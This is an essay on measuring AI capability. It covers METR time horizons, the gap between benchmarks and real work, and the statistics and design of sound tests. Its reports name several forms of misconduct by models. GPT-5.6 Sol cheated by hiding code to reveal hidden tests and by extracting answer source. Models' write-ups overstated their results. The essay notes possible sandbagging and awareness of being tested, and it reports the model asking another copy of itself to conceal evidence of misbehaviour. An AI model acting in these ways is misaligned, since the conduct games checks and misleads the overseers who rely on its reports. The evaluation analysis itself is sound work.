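In one task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The feedback showed that the largest remaining error lay in one part of the analysis, so the agent concentrated on that part. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run. Someone running a business gets far fewer chances to learn from feedback.

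*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. To measure this, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored about equally, around 7 out of 100, and recorded how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. A larger share of later models' submissions were improvements, so the faster gains didn't come only from submitting more often. But a model with more prior knowledge of a subject may still score low on its first attempt and then improve quickly by using that knowledge, which this measure would count as faster learning.

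## Comparing test results with real work

The agents in *EdgeBench* could submit their work hundreds of times in a day and get a score each time, which few jobs allow. If an agent planned a new line of cakes for the baker, she wouldn't know for months whether customers liked it, and she might never know whether a different line would have sold better. Test results may therefore overstate what models can do at work. METR has acknowledged this problem since it introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper reported that the models of the day couldn't reliably handle even remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their fast-rising abilities corresponded to real-world impact.

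Researchers can look for such a difference by testing whether models do as well on judgment tasks as on checkable ones, or by observing what happens when people hand real work to agents.

### Tasks with a quick check

Some of the most striking recent results come from cybersecurity, where an attacker usually learns quickly whether an attempt worked. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was hardened and its designers had left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

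The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than it intended. The models also didn't have to plan for a human security team that might notice the intrusion and close accounts or disconnect machines. The result is strong evidence that models can carry out a long technical project against a fixed obstacle, but it doesn't show how they would do against an opponent who responds.

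Models also do well on very long programming tasks when they have something to compare their work with. METR describes early results from MirrorCode, an April 2026 benchmark, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks. In one task, an agent rewrote a 16,000-line program. Anyone rewriting an existing program can check the copy against the original at every stage, so mistakes need not accumulate unnoticed.

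In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

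Reinforcement learning, which suits tasks with checkable answers, probably explains part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools and that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

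### Tasks that people have to judge

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that matter for AI research but have no automatic score. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR nonetheless describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

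These two findings are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard. A test can be sound but not worth running, perhaps because it repeats an existing one or measures something nobody needs to know. The ratings improved over the year, but they have no unit like hours, so nobody can say how many times better the designs have become. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

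Another task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR (2026) also used rated arguments, from a dataset it calls Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. Arguments have no answer key, so a tester has to treat somebody's ratings as the standard. If a model gives a low score to an argument that the raters liked, it may have reasoned badly or noticed a flaw that they missed. The second possibility will matter more as models improve.

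Evidence of this kind is also scarce. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It added a few of its own tests, among them Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Somebody has to read each report to judge its quality, which limits how many runs a tester can do.

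In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

Epoch's result shows that the models couldn't match a good human discovery on demand, which is a high standard. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher, because Epoch compared the models with a method that worked. Most of researchers' ideas for improving training fail, and the failures rarely become famous enough for anyone to build a test around them. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short.

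The test also becomes a weaker measure of invention as newer models learn about the human method. Two such models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their scores reflect both invention and memory, so measuring invention again requires a discovery more recent than the newest model's training data.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are very few, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to please with a different answer. Still, the study separates the ability to build and run what research requires from the ability to produce research that experts in the subject accept, which a single score usually combines.

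### Beating experts at choosing experiments

TasteVal seems to contradict this, because choosing experiments sounds like a matter of judgment, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient at it as the best of the 24 experts' attempts at each task. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports the same result as a share of resources (1/2.3 is about 43%). It describes TasteVal as a narrow test and not as evidence of superiority in research overall.

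The ratio measures how much computing power an agent spends on experiments to get a given result, so it doesn't mean that the model's results are 2.3 times as good. Suppose each doubling of the experimental budget adds three points to the result. An agent that is 2.3 times as efficient is 1.2 doublings ahead, so with the same budget it would finish 3.6 points higher. That efficiency may be valuable when experiments cost millions of dollars, but the lead in quality is modest.

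The results can all be true mainly because they cover different parts of research. In TasteVal, the model starts with a question somebody else has chosen, and a fixed coding agent carries out each experiment the model proposes. The model uses the results to decide what to try next. This is like a baker who has decided to make sourdough and wants to find the right oven temperature in as few loaves as possible. Whether her shop should sell sourdough at all is a different problem, which she can't settle by baking more test loaves.

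Epoch's test required an idea that might never come from small improvements to existing methods. METR's design task required knowing which tests its researchers lacked, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues the work had to convince people who knew the subject well. TasteVal's tasks are open-ended, but its feedback makes them closer to checkable tasks than the other three are.

The models also differ in age. Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a model three months older than Opus 5.5 would be only about 1.15 times as efficient as the best human attempts. Opus 5.5 might therefore do better on Epoch's test than Sol and Fable 5 did. But METR rated some newer models, including Opus 5.5, only "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, so age can't be the whole explanation.

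AI companies divide work between people and AI roughly as these tests would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, with humans still involved, but is not significantly accelerating the process from end to end.

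### From an employee's request to a time horizon

A METR task comes with a human completion time and a scoring program, but an employee's request that an agent find out why a training run crashed has neither. To calculate a time horizon from such requests, a company first has to estimate how long each would have taken a person, usually without anyone having done it, and somebody has to decide whether the agent succeeded. The company can then group the requests by estimated human time, calculate the success rate in each group and find the length at which the rate drops to 50% or 80%.

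OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours.

OpenAI's agents failed on more than half of the requests in a group where METR's test results suggest they should have failed on a fifth or less. The best models reached a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November. The success rate of such a model on a three-hour task depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It would be 89% with the slope of GPT-5's curve and 80% with the flatter curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on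 the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

This doesn't contradict the claim about the research intern, because an agent can complete some well-defined tasks that take people several days and still fail on half the ordinary requests that take an afternoon.

### Naam's comparison

Naam presents the same gap as a difference in task length, which makes it look much larger. Because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with METR's horizons, Naam could convert each model's score into an expected horizon at the 80% level. Naam then compared these with horizons from inside two companies, taken from OpenAI's November post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

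In another comparison, Naam puts the horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. The company estimates are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios use the same company estimates, the converted horizons for matching models were between 6 and 7 hours.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because testers need to score success mechanically. Witkin had already argued, in *Against the METR graph*, that the design of METR's benchmark is inadequate for tracking AI capability. Naam adds data from actual use, and also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

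The same gap sounds more dramatic when expressed in task length than in success rates. Success rates of 80% on twelve-minute tasks and 46% on three-hour tasks fit a single, gently falling curve, which crosses 50% at a little over two hours. At the 50% level, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times as long. On a curve this flat, a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the horizon considerably. Someone who manages a team of agents will notice that they fail about half the time on afternoon-length requests, which "33 times" conveys poorly.

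### How solid the ratio is

Naam's post lists three objections from readers, including that the index may not be the right measure to start from. The conversion is indeed fragile, because equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of task length, so a small error in the score multiplies the estimated hours. METR's older suite also gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours, which left little data on which to base the conversion for the strongest models.

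METR's direct measurements suggest that the 26.7-hour figure, and the ratios of 133 and 177 that depend on it, are several times too high. In METR's earlier fits, a model's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 14 times for Opus 4.6. On that basis, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours should have a 50% horizon of 147 to 374 hours, or about one to two working months. In November, after more than two further months of progress, the best models' 50% horizon was reported to be about a working week.

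The ratios for matching models are more reliable. Dividing 40 hours by 14 and by 5.5 gives an 80% horizon of about 3 to 7 hours, and the converted horizons of 6 to 7 hours are at the top of that range. The range is 14 to 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a better conversion might halve Naam's figure, but most of the gap would remain.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Naam calls it irresponsible that Anthropic has not released comparable figures. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled gives the objection some support. But a 33-fold difference in task length is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest rate. Anthropic would need an 18-month lead over OpenAI for the comparison not to apply to it at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does not suggest such a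 lead. It describes the model as still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

The third objection concerns impossible tasks. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, for instance because the data they refer to no longer exist or the effect they want explained isn't real. A benchmark designer removes such tasks, but in a company's records they count as failures. If a share *u* of requests is impossible and a model succeeds on the others with probability *p*, its measured success rate is

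(1 − *u*) × *p*

To score 80% overall, the model has to succeed on more than 80% of the requests that can be completed, and it can do that only on shorter ones. The table shows how much this shortens the time horizon on a curve with GPT-5's slope.

| Impossible requests | Success needed on the rest for 80% overall | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
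| 5% | 84% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 94% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 99% | 39 | 1.8 |

If 20% of requests were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate, however short the tasks. A 19% share alone would account for a gap as large as the one Naam found. The 80% horizon is a poor measure for records of real requests because it depends so heavily on a few percentage points of impossible ones.

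Impossible requests don't explain the lower success rate on longer tasks, though. Even if 19% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour requests were impossible, its agents would have completed only 57% of the rest. About 43% of the requests would have to be impossible for the success rate on the rest to reach 80%, and researchers who use these agents every day seem unlikely to make that many impossible requests.

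Another reason to distrust the exact ratio is that task length may not track difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes, and both company horizons fall in that range. If company requests follow the same pattern, a slightly higher success rate could raise OpenAI's horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13. But a small improvement in the models should then also have lengthened the internal horizon quickly, which is not what Naam reports for June to October. Either company requests do get harder over that range, or something other than ability, such as impossible requests, is keeping the success rate down.

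METR's human times also come from contractors who are new to each project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a request that counts as half an hour for them might count as two hours in METR's suite. This effect could be larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a consistent bias in the human times, but familiarity would have to make people 33 times as fast to explain the whole gap.

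Several modest effects can multiply into a large one. If insiders are three times as fast as METR's contractors and 10% of requests are impossible, the two effects together would shorten an 80% horizon about sevenfold, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to just under fivefold. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real ones, but the example suggests that a substantial part of Naam's gap comes from how people measure the two horizons. The rest probably reflects a real difference between test tasks and work.

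The widening gap is harder to interpret because employees change what they ask for. If agents become good at fixing simple bugs, researchers will start giving them vaguer problems that take a person just as long. The success rate for two-hour requests may then stay level even though the agents have improved. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. A company could measure how fast its agents are improving by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

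### Messy tasks and work that only passes the tests

METR's research gives two reasons to expect a real difference. One is that agents do worse on messier tasks, which are common in work inside a company. For example, an agent asked to make the training data cleaner has to decide what counts as clean, which sources to leave alone and when to stop. A colleague would ask or already know.

AI agents' performance drops when METR scores their work holistically, judging whether the whole piece is good enough to use. The difference between passing tests and being usable is clear in software, because a project's maintainers read each proposed change before they accept it. Suppose an agent fixes a program that gets dates wrong in leap years. The fix passes every test, but it copies forty lines that already exist elsewhere in the project, leaves the documentation out of date and renames a function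 that other programs rely on. A maintainer would rightly reject it, because these shortcuts would make the program harder for the next person to work on.

Rejections by maintainers affect a time horizon the same way impossible requests do. If maintainers turn down a quarter of the changes that pass the tests, regardless of task length, the success rate can't exceed 75%. The model then has no 80% horizon under holistic scoring, even if its horizon on the tests is several hours.

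Automatic scoring makes agents look better than they are, but counting every rejected change as a failure can make them look worse. A maintainer may need only ten minutes to fix a rejected change, for example by removing copied lines and restoring an old name. A company judging whether agents are useful should therefore ask how much of its employees' time they save. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. It also points out that people with AI tools take on different tasks, so a gain measured on their old tasks can differ greatly from the gain in the value of their work.

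How much time an AI agent saves depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Take a three-hour task on which agents succeed 46% of the time, and suppose that an employee does the whole task herself whenever the agent fails. If she needs 20 minutes to check the result, she spends an average of 117 minutes per task, saving about an hour. If the result is a research proposal or a business plan that takes her 90 minutes to assess, she spends an average of 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

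## Checking that a score can be trusted

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and calculated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not endorse any of the three figures.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR caught the model cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that agents can often write and run code, which gives them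 many chances to cheat.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. The table shows its success rate under each way of counting the cheating attempts, next to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cheating runs count as | Assumption about an honest attempt | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon (95% interval) |
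|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | It would have failed | 30% | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Nothing (dropped) | It would have gone like the other runs | 50% | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Successes | It would have succeeded | 70% | Over 270 hours |

On a curve with GPT-5's slope, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% makes the horizon eight times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest figure is 24 times its lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Depending on the counting rule, the new model therefore looks either no better than earlier models or far ahead of them all.

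METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is useful for estimating how often an agent will do the work honestly, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. When assessing risk, understating ability is more dangerous than overstating it. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding loopholes, which is a different skill from finishing a long software project.

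Dropping the runs in which a model cheated is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes likely failures and makes the score too high. Dropping GPT-5.6 Sol's runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or nearly six working years.

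The 270-hour figure is no better, because it is far longer than any of METR's tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught every cheat, since any it missed counted as a success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement but a weak check, because the scores came from the model's developer and a past trend can't show whether a new model departs from it.

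### How later reports deal with it

METR adds a public model to its time-horizon page only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on 6 October that the page's last logged update was on 8 May, before the GPT-5.6 Sol report. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on a single training task and on information from Anthropic. One task is easier to check for cheating than a suite of 228, but it covers much less of what a model can do.

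In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a test of long computer tasks, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked successful runs for signs that the agent had reached the hidden grading files, then replaced affected results with clean reruns. This works well if the tester closes the loophole before the rerun. Otherwise a model gets new attempts until it solves the task honestly or cheats without anyone noticing.

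It also matters who approved a report's text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text.

### Scores that are too low

A score can also be too low because of weak elicitation, which means that the tester made too little effort to get the model's best performance. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the same benchmark, which has 46 tasks, such as repairing a program that detects heatwaves in climate data. An agent works through a text terminal for at most 90 minutes. It gets partial credit for each part of a task, and a task counts as solved at 95% of full credit.

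When the benchmark came out in July 2026, the best model solved 15.2% of the tasks. An October revision put Grok 4.5 first with 28.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 15.2%, or seven tasks. These scores are weaker evidence that models can't sustain long work than they seem, because 79% of the unsolved runs ended when time ran out while the agent was still working. Still, few of those runs would have succeeded with a few extra minutes, since no model averaged more than 35% of the credit on them.

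Version 2.0 doubles the limit to three hours, fixes faults in the tasks and the testing software, and adds 31 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 48.1% of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 41.6%. The new tasks account for much of the rise. In 30 of them, the agent sees examples of what an unknown program does and must write one that behaves the same way. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18.

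The other 47 tasks are the original 46 plus one addition. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of them (30%), double its earlier success rate on almost the same tasks, although the model had not changed. GPT-6 Astra solved 13, so its overall lead comes entirely from the new kind of task.

Extra time and fewer faults probably explain part of this doubling. Another possible cause is that the new scaffold checks an agent's work whenever it declares a task finished, and sends the work back if it doesn't pass. In runs where it never solved the task, GPT-6 Astra declared the task finished an average of 24 times. An employee's agent has no hidden checker to correct it, so a score obtained this way may overstate how well the agent would do unsupervised.

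Time limits also favour models that run on fast services. Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, typically needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a task, but it took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for the fastest model. It came fourth with a three-hour limit per task but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit. Several of the benchmark's researchers work at Tencent. The longer limit is easy to defend, but such technical choices can help a company's own model, so the time limit should be reported with the score.

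Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from quite different tests. *T1* (2026) reports results on the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench with a limit of one hour and 60 turns, whereas runs in the benchmark's own study averaged 239 turns.

The scaffold can shift a score in either direction. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of the five models tested, only GPT-4o and o3 had success rates that differed by more than chance would explain. Both scored higher with the old scaffold, which probably suited them better.

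A tester can check whether the budget was too small by rerunning some failures with twice the time and text. If many succeed, the published score is only a lower bound. These reruns are expensive because an agent typically resends its whole history at every step, and the history keeps growing. In version 2.0, a task solved in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one solved in the first, before any discount for repeated text.

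### Models that recognise a test

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Claude Fable 5.2 performed poorly in a simulated year of running a vending machine after recalling details of the benchmark. A model might also underperform deliberately, for example to seem less dangerous, so a low score on a test of a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

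There is no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately underperformed in METR's test. But OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. METR would be more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

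### What a few runs can show

Five runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model makes a profit in three out of five runs of a simulated company, its measured success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. A model with a true rate of 15% would succeed three or more times in five only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 95% would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

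With more runs, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of independent runs. When *p* is near one half, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 96 runs. A margin of 5 points takes 384, since halving the margin requires four times as many runs. The successful CEO-Bench run by GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $153, so 96 like it would cost about $14,700. At the $810 that GPT-6 Astra spent on a run of Vending-Bench 2, they would cost nearly $78,000.

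GPT-6 Astra's 48.1% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes from one run on each of 77 tasks and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Its lead of five tasks over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck.

### Why ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

The formula for the margin requires independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are far from independent, because an agent that lacks the knowledge for a task will probably fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption in METR's standard fit "certainly wrong", though they say the resulting curves may still be right.

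Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent runs the data are worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *r* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of about two hours give a rough estimate of *ρ*. It always solved a third of these tasks and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of solving each remaining task, the success rates of the three groups were 1, 0 and ½. Their variance is 1/6, and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4, gives a correlation of 2/3.

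With that correlation, ten runs on each of ten tasks give only about as much information as 14 independent runs, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 26. Even unlimited runs on those ten tasks would give no more information than 15 independent runs. A tester with money for 100 runs learns far more about a model's general ability by running 100 different tasks once each.

Repeating one task helps if the question is about that task. A hundred runs of CEO-Bench would show fairly precisely how often a model goes bankrupt in that simulated market, but not how it would do in a different one.

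The choice of tasks can change a score substantially even in a large suite. METR (2026) considers it the most important source of uncertainty in time horizons, often amounting to a factor of two in each direction. Removing the suite's 34 public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

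The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's score when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### The price of a human baseline

A comparison with people has the same problem of small numbers and usually costs more. If all 15 people in Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers study had used their full 60 hours at $30 an hour, their pay would have totaled $27,000, or $40,500 with the largest bonuses. The study produced 13 usable results, and with that many, the 95% interval for the median runs from the third-lowest score to the third-highest, which covers most of the group.

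Measuring how long people take becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. In METR's January suite, 26 tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated human times, and four human attempts at each would take at least 832 hours. For a task that takes a working week, four attempts would take 160 hours. If a skilled engineer charges $100 an hour, that is $16,000 per task, or $480,000 for thirty tasks. Some of that money would go to failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times.

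Expert estimates are much cheaper than timed attempts but less accurate. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. These errors also tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it.

### Designing a sound test

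To find out whether a model can manage a business, a tester could build a program that generates many different simulated markets, then count how often the model earns more than a simple rule-based program. The table gives rough costs for one model at $153 per run.

| Step | Cost | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule on cheating before the first run | A day of writing, and about $2,900 to read 192 records | Picking the count that gives the preferred score |
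| Build an unfamiliar setting | Several weeks of design work | Credit for remembered advice |
| Delay the effects of some decisions | Longer and more expensive runs | Credit for trial and error |
| Write a rule-based baseline | A few days of programming | Credit for profits that any steady policy would earn |
| Test people under the same conditions | $27,000 before bonuses | Treating a lead over other models as a lead over people |
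| Repeat the test with changed names or rules | 96 more runs, about $14,700 | Credit for a familiar pattern |
| Run enough different markets | 96 runs, about $14,700 | Treating luck as skill |

The cost of reading the records assumes half an hour for each, at $30 an hour. A test of strategy needs a cheating rule that separates forbidden shortcuts from clever play. Reading the simulator's source code is clearly cheating, but the tester also has to decide in advance whether an agent may make up a rival's price when it haggles with a supplier. Epoch accepted GPT-6 Astra's use of an overpowered card as legitimate. The rule should also cover how to treat a run in which the model cheats. A good choice is to count the run as a failure in the main result, publish the other two counts beside it, then close the loophole and run the market again.

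An unfamiliar setting stops being unfamiliar once its details enter the training data of new models, so the tester should keep some markets private. Delaying effects is useful only if it makes the task harder. The tester can check this by running a few markets in which the same effects arrive immediately. If the model does as well with the delay as without it, the test probably isn't measuring foresight.

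CEO-Bench's baseline has a head start in the markets where the models compete. To avoid this, the tester should tune the rule-based program on practice markets and not change it afterward.

For a fair comparison, people need the same information, tools and number of attempts as the model, and they should play a sample of the same markets. If 15 people play one market each, the share who beat the rule-based program has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large gap but too small to show that a model has matched people.

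Changing the names in a test catches different errors from changing its rules. New names leave the best strategy the same, so a drop in the score means the model relied on familiar words, as some did on renamed planning problems. New rules change the best strategy, which exposes models that keep applying a familiar one. For example, a model might keep cutting prices after customers start to take a price cut as a sign of poor quality.

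The priced items in the table total about $59,000. A tester with only $20,000 could keep the cheating rule, the baseline and the first 96 markets, and leave out the people and the changed version. The result could then show that a model beats a simple program in these markets, but not how the model compares with a human manager.
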